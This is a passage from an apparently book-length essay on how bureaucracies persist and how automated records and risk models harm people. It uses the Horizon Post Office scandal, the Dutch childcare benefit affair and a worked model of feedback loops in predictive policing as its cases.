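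In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that self-interested senior officials would rather work on interesting problems in a small elite department, close to ministers, than seek bigger budgets. A larger budget benefits everyone in the bureau a little, while the official who fights for it makes most of the effort. Senior officials also gain little from managing thousands more junior staff. To get the work they prefer, they reshape the bureau by passing routine work to separate agencies or contractors. The British government did much the same in its Next Steps programme, which separated service delivery from policy advice.

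Niskanen's officials would presumably resist software that shrank their department, while Dunleavy's might welcome it because it would relieve them of work they never wanted to manage. So even if officials are selfish, we can't infer from that whether a bureau will grow, shrink or automate.

### A polio charity after the vaccine

In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to what doctors diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Local volunteers ran its March of Dimes campaigns, which collected small donations from millions of Americans. The money paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In April 1955 the scientists who had evaluated a huge field trial announced that the vaccine worked.

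The sociologist David Sills was studying the foundation's volunteers in these years, and published his findings as *The Volunteers* in 1957. The foundation had nearly achieved the goal it existed for and could have closed, but Sills expected it to find another. It had local chapters all over the country and a national headquarters that could direct them, and many volunteers valued the work for reasons beyond polio. In 1958, the foundation's leaders announced that they would take up birth defects and arthritis. It later became known as the March of Dimes and concentrated on the health of mothers and babies.

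Sociologists call this goal succession. It differs from goal displacement because the leaders adopt the new purpose openly, and supporters can leave if they dislike it.

The Townsend movement declined even though its leaders wanted it to survive. Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, built a mass campaign for old-age pensions in the 1930s, but it lost much of its appeal after Congress created Social Security. The sociologist Sheldon Messinger described in 1955 how its leaders kept it going with social events and vitamin sales while membership dwindled. They had no new cause that people would support.

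The polio foundation therefore persisted by offering donors and volunteers another purpose they cared about, so it still depended on human purposes. A charity's donors may not notice if its patients get little, because the donors don't receive the help themselves. But this charity had helped to pay for the vaccine that nearly finished its work.

*Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (Washington Monthly, 1976) describes how the Federal Energy Administration took on a new purpose. The United States set up the agency in rudimentary form in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo. It was supposed to regulate oil and gas and promote conservation for a couple of years. It then took up "energy independence", the idea that the country should import no fuel and so be immune to any future embargo. That goal could take decades to achieve.

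The agency's officials still had to persuade Congress to extend its life. In 1976 Congress extended it by 18 months, less than half of what the officials had wanted. In 1977 Congress abolished the agency and gave its functions to the new Department of Energy, where much of its work continued.

### Luhmann's organisations made of decisions

Officials' motives hardly matter in the theory of organisations developed by the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, a former administrative lawyer. He borrowed the word autopoiesis, meaning self-production, from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They had used it for living cells, whose parts continually produce the parts that make up the cell. Luhmann argued that an organisation similarly consists of decisions that produce further decisions, and that its staff are part of its environment.

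Suppose an agency decides to offer a grant. Someone must then decide who qualifies, which depends on an earlier decision about what counts as income. If a refused applicant objects, someone must decide the objection, and if many object, managers must decide whether to hire more staff. Each decision builds on earlier ones and leaves something for later ones to settle. Even if the officials retire or are replaced along the way, the sequence still makes sense as the history of one organisation.

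Officials also tend to rely on earlier decisions without knowing the doubts behind them. One official may hesitate for an hour over an applicant's income, but the next sees only a figure. Luhmann, following the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, called this uncertainty absorption. It allows an organisation to act quickly, but it also lets mistakes pass from one office to another without anyone rechecking the evidence.

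Luhmann distinguished programmes that specify a goal from conditional programmes, which require a certain decision whenever certain facts hold. He saw early on that conditional programmes suited computers, and in 1966 he wrote a book about law and automation in public administration.

The obvious objection is that decisions don't produce anything. People make decisions, or build machines that do, and somebody has to pay for both. A cell turns food into more cell, but a refusal letter doesn't fund the wages of the clerk who writes the next one. Luhmann, however, already held that organisations depend on people's minds and on outside money, much as a cell depends on nutrients. He claimed only that earlier decisions determine what counts as the next decision.

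That reply saves the theory but limits it to explaining why one decision creates a need for another, not why anybody makes the next one. When an agency loses its funding, thousands of objections may be pending in its files, and they will stay undecided. The theory does not identify the feedback that a functional explanation needs, in which decisions help bring in the money and staff for more decisions. It is useful here mostly because it describes continuity without assuming that a human makes each decision.

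### How long government agencies last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested whether organisations hardly ever close, as these accounts could suggest. His pilot study of the federal government compared the organisations inside executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 on his 1923 list, 148 still existed in 1973 and 27, or about 15 per cent, had gone.

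Lewis (2002) got a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, to list 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but his counts make it 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

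Much of the difference comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He looked only at 1923 and 1973, so an agency that opened in 1934 and closed in 1943 would appear on neither of his lists. Short lives were common in that period. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 federal organisations from Roosevelt's first term and found that 54 per cent lasted no more than twelve years. Only 16 still existed in 2007.

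Many of the agencies on Kaufman's 1923 list had also already survived their most dangerous years. Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the risk of termination was highest about five years after an agency began. Kaufman's agencies all belonged to executive departments, which may be safer places than independent commissions, and many carried out core functions of the state. Boin and colleagues note that Kaufman readily admitted his selection heavily favoured continuity.

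Lewis's count of deaths also includes some changes that others might call reorganisations. An agency counted as terminated if it lost its name, its location and its old set of functions, even if staff and some of the work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. Lewis also treated the National Biological Service as terminated, though most of its staff and functions went to the Geological Survey.

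The studies are therefore compatible. Old bureaus inside departments tend to last, while new agencies often don't, and when an agency disappears, its work often continues under another name.

Lewis also estimated what affects a surviving agency's risk of termination in any given year. The risk was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Agencies created by Congress through statute faced roughly half the risk of those created by executive action. Wars raised the risk considerably, because presidents reorganise the government to fight them. Carpenter found that agencies were less likely to end when deficits were high, so a shortage of money seems to matter less than one might expect.

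Political parties sometimes abolish organisations they created themselves. Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83 per cent of the New Deal organisations that ended. The Reagan administration, which had promised to cut bureaucracy, abolished none of them.

Some agencies outlived their purposes by decades. Boin and colleagues cite the Federal Helium Reserve, which the government created in the 1920s to supply a fleet of airships and which lasted until 1995. The Bureau of Mines, established to improve miners' safety, survived for more than twenty years after the government set up a rival agency for the same task. But when a new Republican majority cut off its funds in 1995, it closed within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. Closing the bureau should have been much harder if officials' interest in survival were as powerful as some of the theories imply.

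Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organisations die and found the highest average mortality in the American federal government, with private companies second. A bankrupt firm and an agency that has merged with another may both count as deaths, but the agency's staff are more likely to keep their jobs, so the higher mortality does not show that federal agencies are riskier employers.

These studies undermine the idea that agencies are immortal, but none of them measured whether the surviving agencies still served anyone. An agency's function often outlasts the agency itself because, as Lewis notes, the federal government rarely gives up the authority to carry out an activity once a law has established it.

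### What would remain if the staff went

Software has no salary or pension to protect, so replacing most of an agency's staff with it would remove many of the people whose motives Weber, Michels and Niskanen relied on in their explanations. The managers, ministers and suppliers who remained would still have careers and budgets to protect, and a minister who had promised savings might defend the software as keenly as clerks had defended their jobs. But the agency would have fewer people of its own to lobby for it, and fewer who could find it a new purpose when the old one ended, as the polio foundation's leaders did.

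Rules don't depend on those motives. Merton's officials came to value rules above purposes only after years of training and promotion, whereas a program applies its rules strictly from the first day. A program that checked for five years' continuous residence would also have rejected Balchen, without any timidity or professional pride. Legal authority and records remain when the staff leave. Luhmann's chain of decisions can also continue, because one program can start from another's result.

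The public's dependence on the bureaucracy would survive automation and might deepen. Weber argued that the public could not replace trained officials at short notice. After twenty years of automation, there may be hardly any trained officials left to call back, so the public would depend on the software and the few people who understood it. The habit of obedience would also survive, because judges, police and ordinary citizens have it as well as clerks.

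Weber's observation that a bureaucracy works for whoever controls it would apply even more strongly to an automated one. Frederick's officials could quietly ignore a decree, but ordinary rule-based software follows the new rules once someone has changed them. Automation would therefore remove a source of resistance to both good and bad orders.

Careers and budgets mainly explain why organisations grow, lobby for themselves and look for new work, while rules, records and other people's dependence on them mainly explain why they are hard to change or replace. An agency that kept only its rules, records and dependants would probably behave less like the polio foundation than like the Helium Reserve, which kept doing the same work after the airships it served had stopped flying. It would probably continue until somebody stopped paying for it.

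## When the record outranks the person it describes

An office that lost most of its staff but kept its records would treat people according to those records. Most of the time nobody would notice a difference. But if an entry were wrong, the office would act on it, and the person it described would have to prove the mistake.

This usually happens in four steps. A person or a program makes an entry about someone, such as an address or a cash balance. Other offices copy it. One of them stops a payment or demands money because of it. The person it describes then has to disprove it, often when only the office can see the data behind it. If they fail, the office may treat that as evidence that the entry was right.

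Something like this happened to thousands of people with the British Post Office's accounting system and with Dutch childcare benefit. Both cases became national scandals, so courts and parliaments have worked out in some detail what the software did and what people decided.

### One address in many databases

Every Dutch municipality records who lives at which address. The entries go into a national civil registry used by the tax authority, pension funds, health insurers and many other bodies. The law requires public bodies to use the registry's data instead of asking people again. Officials who doubt an entry have to report it to the municipality.

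In *The digital cage* (2018), Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak used this registry to study administrative exclusion, in which people entitled to a service do not get it because of how the administration works. The title adapts "iron cage", the English phrase for Weber's image of a rational order that people cannot escape. In *Dismantling Digital Cages* (2022), Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe use "digital cage" for algorithms and data systems so rigid that automation creates its own reality.

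Suppose a Dutch municipality writes to a woman at her address, gets no answer, and sends an inspector who finds nobody home. After further enquiries, it may record that she has left for an unknown destination. Other organisations receive the change automatically. Her benefits and health insurance may then end, because both generally depend on living in the Netherlands, even though nobody has checked whether she still needs a doctor.

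NLUUG, a Dutch computing association that hosted a talk by Widlak, gives his example of Esther, who was often abroad for work and lost her parking permit and her voting rights. The two have no obvious connection except that both depended on the same record.

An accurate entry can also do harm. *We are not our data but we are treated as if we are* (2026), an article by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, points out that one organisation may count only a monthly salary as income while another includes benefits. If one uses the other's figure, it may reject someone it should have helped. Its staff will also struggle to explain the rejection, because somebody else decided what the figure meant.

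The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Citizens and businesses not yet at centre of basic registers* (2019) reported that people found it very difficult to discover where an error in the shared registers had started. Correcting it and reversing the consequences was nearly impossible without help from an authority that understood the system. The auditors also found good practice, for example at the Land Registry, which helped people correct errors. So errors in shared data need not be permanent if somebody has the job of tracing them.

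Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The Dutch digital infrastructure part 2* quotes a 2011 report in which the Dutch government's own scientific council urged officials to assume that information was probably inaccurate or out of date. It also quotes 2018 research that found that Dutch tax law treated registry data as decisive and so relied on "a fictional state of the facts".

The software in these cases copied an address, as its designers intended. Lawmakers chose to make the data compulsory and to tie so many entitlements to it, and agencies chose to stop payments before checking. After that, an error could spread with hardly any further human decisions.

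Copying an error doesn't confirm it. If ten agencies copy the same wrong address from one registry, they still have only one source for it. An entry reinforces itself only if its consequences support it. For example, a woman who loses her housing benefit because the registry has no address for her may then lose her room, which would make the registry correct. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it, but it doesn't keep the registry going, because the registry exists by statute regardless of how its errors affect people.

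### Horizon and the missing money

Sub-postmasters run local post offices in Britain, mostly as their own small businesses, under contract to the state-owned Post Office. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The sub-postmaster regularly counted the cash and stock, and if the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

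Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015, someone recording an £8,000 cash delivery at a small Scottish branch run from Dalmellington pressed a key several times because the screen seemed to have frozen. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's engineers could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, though the Post Office denied this for years.

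The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated them as liable for any shortfall they couldn't explain. From the mid-2000s, sub-postmasters could not dispute a shortfall on screen. They had to pay or agree to pay before they could start the next accounting period. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having this problem.

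Many sub-postmasters made up the supposed shortfalls from their personal savings, as LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* notes. These payments also hid evidence of the fault. If a sub-postmaster put £500 of her own money into the till, the cash matched Horizon's figure, and the Post Office's books showed an ordinary loss that the person responsible had made good. A manager reviewing thousands of such entries would have concluded that the system was reliable and that many branches were careless.

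Others couldn't pay. Some confirmed on the screen that they had cash they didn't have so they could open the next morning, and hoped the error would correct itself. Signing false accounts is a crime, so they could commit an offence by hiding a shortfall that had never existed.

### How guilty pleas protected the system

The Post Office had its own investigators and lawyers, and it brought most of the prosecutions in England and Wales itself. It was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it also had the contract with the company that held the computer evidence.

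Jo Hamilton ran the post office in South Warnborough, a village in Hampshire. A shortfall of about £2,000 once doubled while she was following the helpline's instructions. She remortgaged her house to pay what she supposedly owed. The Post Office eventually charged her with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007, after the Post Office agreed to drop the theft charge if she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon.

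Pleading guilty was reasonable for a frightened sub-postmaster who might otherwise have gone to prison, but it meant that nobody tested the evidence from the Horizon computer system in court. The file then showed that the sub-postmaster had admitted dishonesty and said nothing against Horizon. The Post Office could point to a growing list of such convictions when the next sub-postmaster complained.

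By 2010 the convictions had become a reason not to check the system. That August, a senior Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that if it appeared to doubt Horizon, it would have to halt its prosecutions and face questions about people already in prison. Two months later, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress who had challenged Horizon at her trial, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from attacking Horizon.

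The number of convictions alone should have worried people. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years. That is roughly seven times as many a year. Either Horizon had exposed a great deal of theft that the Post Office used to miss, or it was reporting theft that hadn't happened. The Post Office preferred the first explanation, and every guilty plea seemed to support it.

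Other counts differ, partly because some include only the prosecutions the Post Office itself brought. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives the public inquiry's figures of about 1,000 people prosecuted, of whom only 50 to 60 were not convicted, and 236 imprisoned.

### The presumption that a computer was working

English law made these cases harder to defend. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly (Law Society Gazette, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). Parliament voted to repeal the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, just as Horizon was reaching the branches. Criminal courts then presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Green (2023), in *Computer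 says guilty*, explains that a court could therefore accept a shortfall as fact on the computer record alone.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It thought the section placed a heavy burden on prosecutors, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone typing in the wrong data. Horizon's errors often looked like data-entry mistakes or theft.

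Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for challenging the presumption as low, and says that once a challenge succeeds, the prosecution must prove the evidence reliable to the criminal standard. But a defendant needs evidence to mount a challenge, and Fujitsu kept the records of known errors and the detailed transaction data, while a sub-postmaster saw a total on a screen. Fujitsu also charged the Post Office for data requests above a yearly allowance. The briefing note *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022) concludes that the difficulty of challenging the presumption is often insurmountable, particularly against a large institution.

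The Post Office also won cases without the presumption. Mayer Brown notes that lawmakers never introduced an equivalent for civil cases. In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster from Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer. In January 2007 the judge held that, because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. His signature therefore had much the same effect as the presumption had in criminal trials. The judge also found that Horizon had been working properly, and the court ordered Castleton to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

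In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the rule, as announced in the government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still treated the presumption as current law after that consultation. Simply restoring the old section would cause difficulties. Breathalysers, phones and card readers all contain software, and the ministry pointed out that cases might take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every computer device was working.

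### The judgment, the Act and the inquiry

Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and the Post Office later hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that an important witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Prosecutions dwindled after that, but the Post Office didn't disclose his advice to the people already convicted. It dismissed Second Sight in 2015.

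More than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. The Post Office spent over £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the first version of the system had not been remotely robust. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office had already agreed to settle for £58 million, most of which went on legal costs.

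The judgment didn't overturn any convictions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39, including Hamilton's and Misra's, but hundreds of others remained. Some of those convicted didn't want to go back to court. In January 2024 an ITV drama about Bates brought the story to millions of viewers. In May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, without anyone having to appeal. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards.

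Parliament very rarely overrules the courts in this way. It may have cleared some people who had stolen, since nobody examined the cases individually. Ministers accepted that risk because case-by-case appeals were too slow, and because Horizon had made the evidence needed to tell the guilty from the innocent unreliable.

In July 2025, a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report, which covers the human consequences and compensation. He found that senior staff knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that the system's data was always accurate (Payne, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, 2025). He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

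The volume on blame has taken longer and had still not appeared by the end of November 2026. The inquiry first has to send warning letters to the people it intends to criticise, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), a journalist's account. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that the police were focusing on 15 suspects and preparing files for prosecutors, but nobody expected quick decisions on charges. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reports that about 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026. The government has set a summer 2027 deadline for applications and announced an investigation into software that some branches used before Horizon.

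### Why Horizon is still in use

The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2026. Every branch needs a system to sell stamps, take deposits and pay out pensions, and the Post Office had abandoned earlier attempts at a replacement. LBC reports that the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract to the end of March 2027. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reports that Accenture will take over running Horizon while OneView Commerce provides new software for the counters. OneView Commerce (2026) announced in August that it had signed a £141 million contract, but the detailed timetable for introducing the new system was still under discussion.

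To explain Horizon's survival, it helps to separate the software from the decisions people made around it. Horizon calculated some balances wrongly. Its designers and managers gave sub-postmasters no button to dispute them. Post Office managers demanded the money, its lawyers prosecuted and bargained over pleas, and executives resisted independent scrutiny. Ministers, who were responsible for the state-owned company, let it fight. The Post Office (2025) more or less accepts this division. Its chair, Nigel Railton, said after the inquiry's first volume that "lots of people made choices over two decades".

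The loop depended on those choices. Without them, a false balance would have led to an argument between a shopkeeper and an accounts department, and after enough arguments someone would probably have looked for a bug. Payments and guilty pleas became evidence that the software was right only because people treated them that way. The convictions stopped when the Post Office stopped prosecuting, even though it kept using Horizon.

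In recent years, at least, Horizon has kept running because branches depend on it, not because people believe it is accurate. Its faults have been widely known since 2019. The payments and convictions sustained the practice of blaming sub-postmasters. That practice therefore seems to have perpetuated itself, while the system it was attached to persists for another reason.

### Dutch childcare benefit

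In the Netherlands, working parents can claim much of the cost of childcare from the state. During the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority paid the benefit in advance based on estimates and settled the exact amount later. Parents had to pay the rest themselves and be able to prove they had.

The tax authority read the law as all or nothing. Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered €9,000, which left the parent to pay €1,000. If she could document only €800 of her share, the authority could demand back the whole €9,000. Families who had claimed for several children over several years could owe tens of thousands of euros that had already gone to the childcare provider.

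Politicians wanted the authority to be strict. In 2013 journalists revealed that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them briefly at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. An entry in the civil registry had been enough to get the money. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry later found that press hype about this fraud had helped push the tax office and other institutions towards a more aggressive approach. *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (Fenger and Simonse, 2024) traces the policy back to the 1990s and describes a law that imposed heavy penalties for benefit fraud even when administrative errors had caused it.

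An interviewee in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) says that administrative bodies resisted the hard line from the outset, even at the highest level. If so, elected politicians had demanded much of the coldness that people commonly blame on a bureaucracy acting by itself.

### The risk model and the missing receipts

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit. Its many indicators included, for a time, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for checking, who wasn't told what had raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A model that learns from past checks can also skew the data it learns from, but the harm in this case didn't depend on that.

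*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes an anti-fraud policy, based on a risk algorithm, that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. Officials also assumed wrongdoing without being prompted by an algorithm. In 2014, a team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, which the team suspected. The team hadn't established that each family had done anything wrong.

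Once an investigation began, parents had to prove their innocence with contracts, invoices and bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. Many sent in thick files and were told only that something was missing. Some later asked for their own files and received pages that were mostly blacked out. Officials could treat a parent's failure to produce the right document as evidence of fraud. They also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Those parents generally couldn't get an ordinary payment plan, which made the debt much harder to manage.

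In *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, Peeters and Widlak (2023) use the scandal to add a fourth stage to Bovens and Zouridis's sequence of street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracies. In an infrastructure-level bureaucracy, a decision depends on data and labels that move between organisations. An official who sees a fraud label on a file may not know who put it there or why, much as one would expect from Luhmann's account of uncertainty absorption.

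### The courts that upheld the rule

Parents could appeal, and some lower courts initially sided with them. But the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. It held that the law did not allow a proportionate amount. These rulings gave the tax authority good reason to think it was acting lawfully and parents' lawyers good reason to advise against appealing.

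The Council of State also advises the government, through a separate division. In 2018 that division warned, in advice published in the Officiële Bekendmakingen (the government's official publications), that people confronted with errors in a digital system would have to prove their own "innocence". It recommended a stricter duty on officials to give reasons for automated decisions. At the time, the Council's judges were still enforcing a version of that burden against parents.

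In October 2019 the judges changed their minds. They ruled that the tax authority could take account of what a parent had actually paid and had to consider whether recovering the full amount would be disproportionate. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, had already advised it in a memo to compensate the Eindhoven parents, and the national ombudsman had published a critical report. Even so, two newsrooms, two persistent members of parliament and the parents themselves had to force the matter into the open. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated the foundational principles of the rule of law. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election that his party won.

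### Compensation and its own errors

The government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each after a fairly quick first check, with further compensation for larger losses. Far more people applied than expected, over 68,000 according to NL Times (2026). It also reports that unnamed sources claimed in June 2026 that about 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. That figure is unconfirmed, and it is weak evidence that individual parents were dishonest, because many people couldn't know whether the authority had treated them as suspects. Children of affected families are also suing the state.

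The scandal, the quick check and the possible overpayments all stemmed from missing documents. The tax authority's records were too poor to show reliably whom it had wronged, and many parents no longer had papers that might have filled the gaps. The state, which had earlier penalized parents for such gaps, now had to bear most of the cost itself.

### Whether the loop needed people

In the childcare case, software selected some of the people officials investigated and passed on the labels attached to them. People wrote the law, chose to read it as all-or-nothing, put nationality into the model, and withheld the reasons for decisions, and judges approved the outcome. Even a perfectly accurate risk model would have sent parents with small gaps in their paperwork into a process that reclaimed their entire benefit.

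The Dutch loop needed fewer human decisions per case than the British one. The Post Office had to take a sub-postmaster to court or persuade her to plead guilty. The Dutch tax authority could stop a benefit and start collecting the debt without asking a judge first, so the parent had to sue, and if she gave up, the demand stood. A program could have requested the document, noted that it hadn't arrived, calculated the full repayment and deducted it from her other benefits.

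Once lawmakers had given the authority these powers and judges had approved its reading of the law, most of the loop could have run without an official. But whether it stayed in place still depended on people who could change the rule. The Council of State changed it in October 2019 by reading the same statute differently, while the risk model was still running.

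## Predictions that produce their own evidence

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare claims for officials to check. If an agency regularly retrains a model like that on the results of its checks, the model learns only about people the agency chose to investigate, many of them because an earlier version of the model had selected them. This selective observation also occurs outside government. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

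The problem is especially clear in policing. PredPol, an American company later known as Geolitica, sold software that forecast where crimes would occur, using a method adapted from the study of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the objection that seismographs are widespread enough to detect an earthquake wherever it happens, but police officers are not everywhere. Victims can report a burglary, but a drug deal usually enters the records only if an officer sees it.

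*Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) gives a real example of arrest records reflecting police priorities. In New York, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police began concentrating on minor offences. Marijuana use surely didn't rise nearly as much.

### One officer and two neighbourhoods

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to a model small enough to solve exactly. Each day, one officer visits one of two neighbourhoods, chosen at random with probability in proportion to the number of crimes already on record there. The record changes only if the officer finds a crime, which is then added to it.

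Mathematicians call this kind of process a Pólya urn. The record is like an urn with a red ball for each crime in A and a black ball for each crime in B. Every day someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in.

Suppose a visit to either neighbourhood has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a crime, but the record starts with 70 crimes in A and 30 in B, perhaps because a former police chief disliked A. Each day the officer goes to A with probability 0.7, so the expected number of new finds per day is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 in A and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 in B. On average, new finds have the same 70 to 30 ratio as the old ones, so the false imbalance persists. After 10,000 days, the record would contain on average 770 crimes in A and 330 in B. This would look like strong evidence that A was more than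 twice as dangerous, although the two neighbourhoods are identical.

Individual runs vary around that average. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. With starting counts of 70 and 30, A's share will usually end up between about 61 and 79 per cent. If the record starts with one crime in each neighbourhood, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, so a few chance finds early on could largely determine where the police go afterwards.

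If the officer had split the visits evenly, each neighbourhood would have produced about 500 finds in 10,000 days, and the record would stand at 570 to 530. The record would still contain the old bias, but it would hardly matter.

The mistake is to count the crimes found and ignore the number of visits. A department that also counted visits would see 700 crimes found in 7,000 visits to A and 300 in 3,000 visits to B, a rate of 10 per cent in both places.

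### When one neighbourhood has slightly more crime

Now suppose a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance of finding a crime, while A stays at 10 per cent. B has about 52 per cent of the crime, so it should get about 52 per cent of the visits. In the model, B eventually gets all of them, whatever the starting record.

If the record again starts at 70 and 30, the expected finds per visit are 0.070 in A and 0.033 in B. A now supplies about 68 per cent of the new finds, so its share of the record falls below 70 per cent. The officer then goes to A slightly less often, which reduces its share of finds further. This shift does not stop at the correct split. When B gets 52 per cent of the visits, it supplies about 54 per cent of the new finds, and its share keeps rising.

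This result gives the end state of the process but not the time needed to reach it. With rates this close, B's record would typically need millions of visits just to catch up with A's, or thousands of years at one visit a day. For any real police force in this position, the inherited bias would be a more serious problem than the runaway feedback.

The process is much faster if the crime rates differ more, if officers find more crimes each day, or if old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the area with more crime, which had only 56.7 per cent of the total.

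Real police forces also hear about crime from residents, which greatly weakens the loop. Suppose reported crimes count as much as discovered ones, and residents report at the true rate everywhere. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, B then gets about 54 per cent of the visits under the paper's formula, instead of all of them. For a pair of Oakland areas with a wider gap, the one with more crime gets about 66 per cent when it should get 61.

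Residents' reports don't match the true crime rate everywhere, though. Isaac cites a study of Milwaukee that found a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

### Correcting for unequal inspection

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the record by leaving out some of the crimes that officers find. The department enters a crime found in A with a probability equal to B's current share of visits, and a crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10 per cent, and A gets 70 per cent of visits while B gets 30 per cent. The department would then enter an average of 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.021 crimes per visit for A and 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021 for B. These equal entries gradually dilute the false imbalance in the record. If B's crime rate is 11 per cent instead, the averages are 0.021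 for A and 0.0231 for B, which matches the 10 to 11 ratio of the crime rates.

To avoid discarding good data, a department could keep every crime it finds and weight each one by the inverse of the chance of the visit that found it. A crime in A would count as 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and a crime in B as 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Survey statisticians have used this method since Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952, because they often have to sample some groups more heavily than others.

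The researchers also applied this correction to PredPol's published algorithm, in 300 simulated one-year runs. They discarded finds before the data reached the software, which they left unchanged. Without the correction, the predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right ratio. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right ratio.

Both versions of the correction work only if every neighbourhood has some chance of a visit. If the officer never goes to B, there are no finds there to weight. Visits must also be equally thorough everywhere. If officers search more people per visit in A than in B, the extra finds will still look like extra crime.

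### When a prediction changes the outcome

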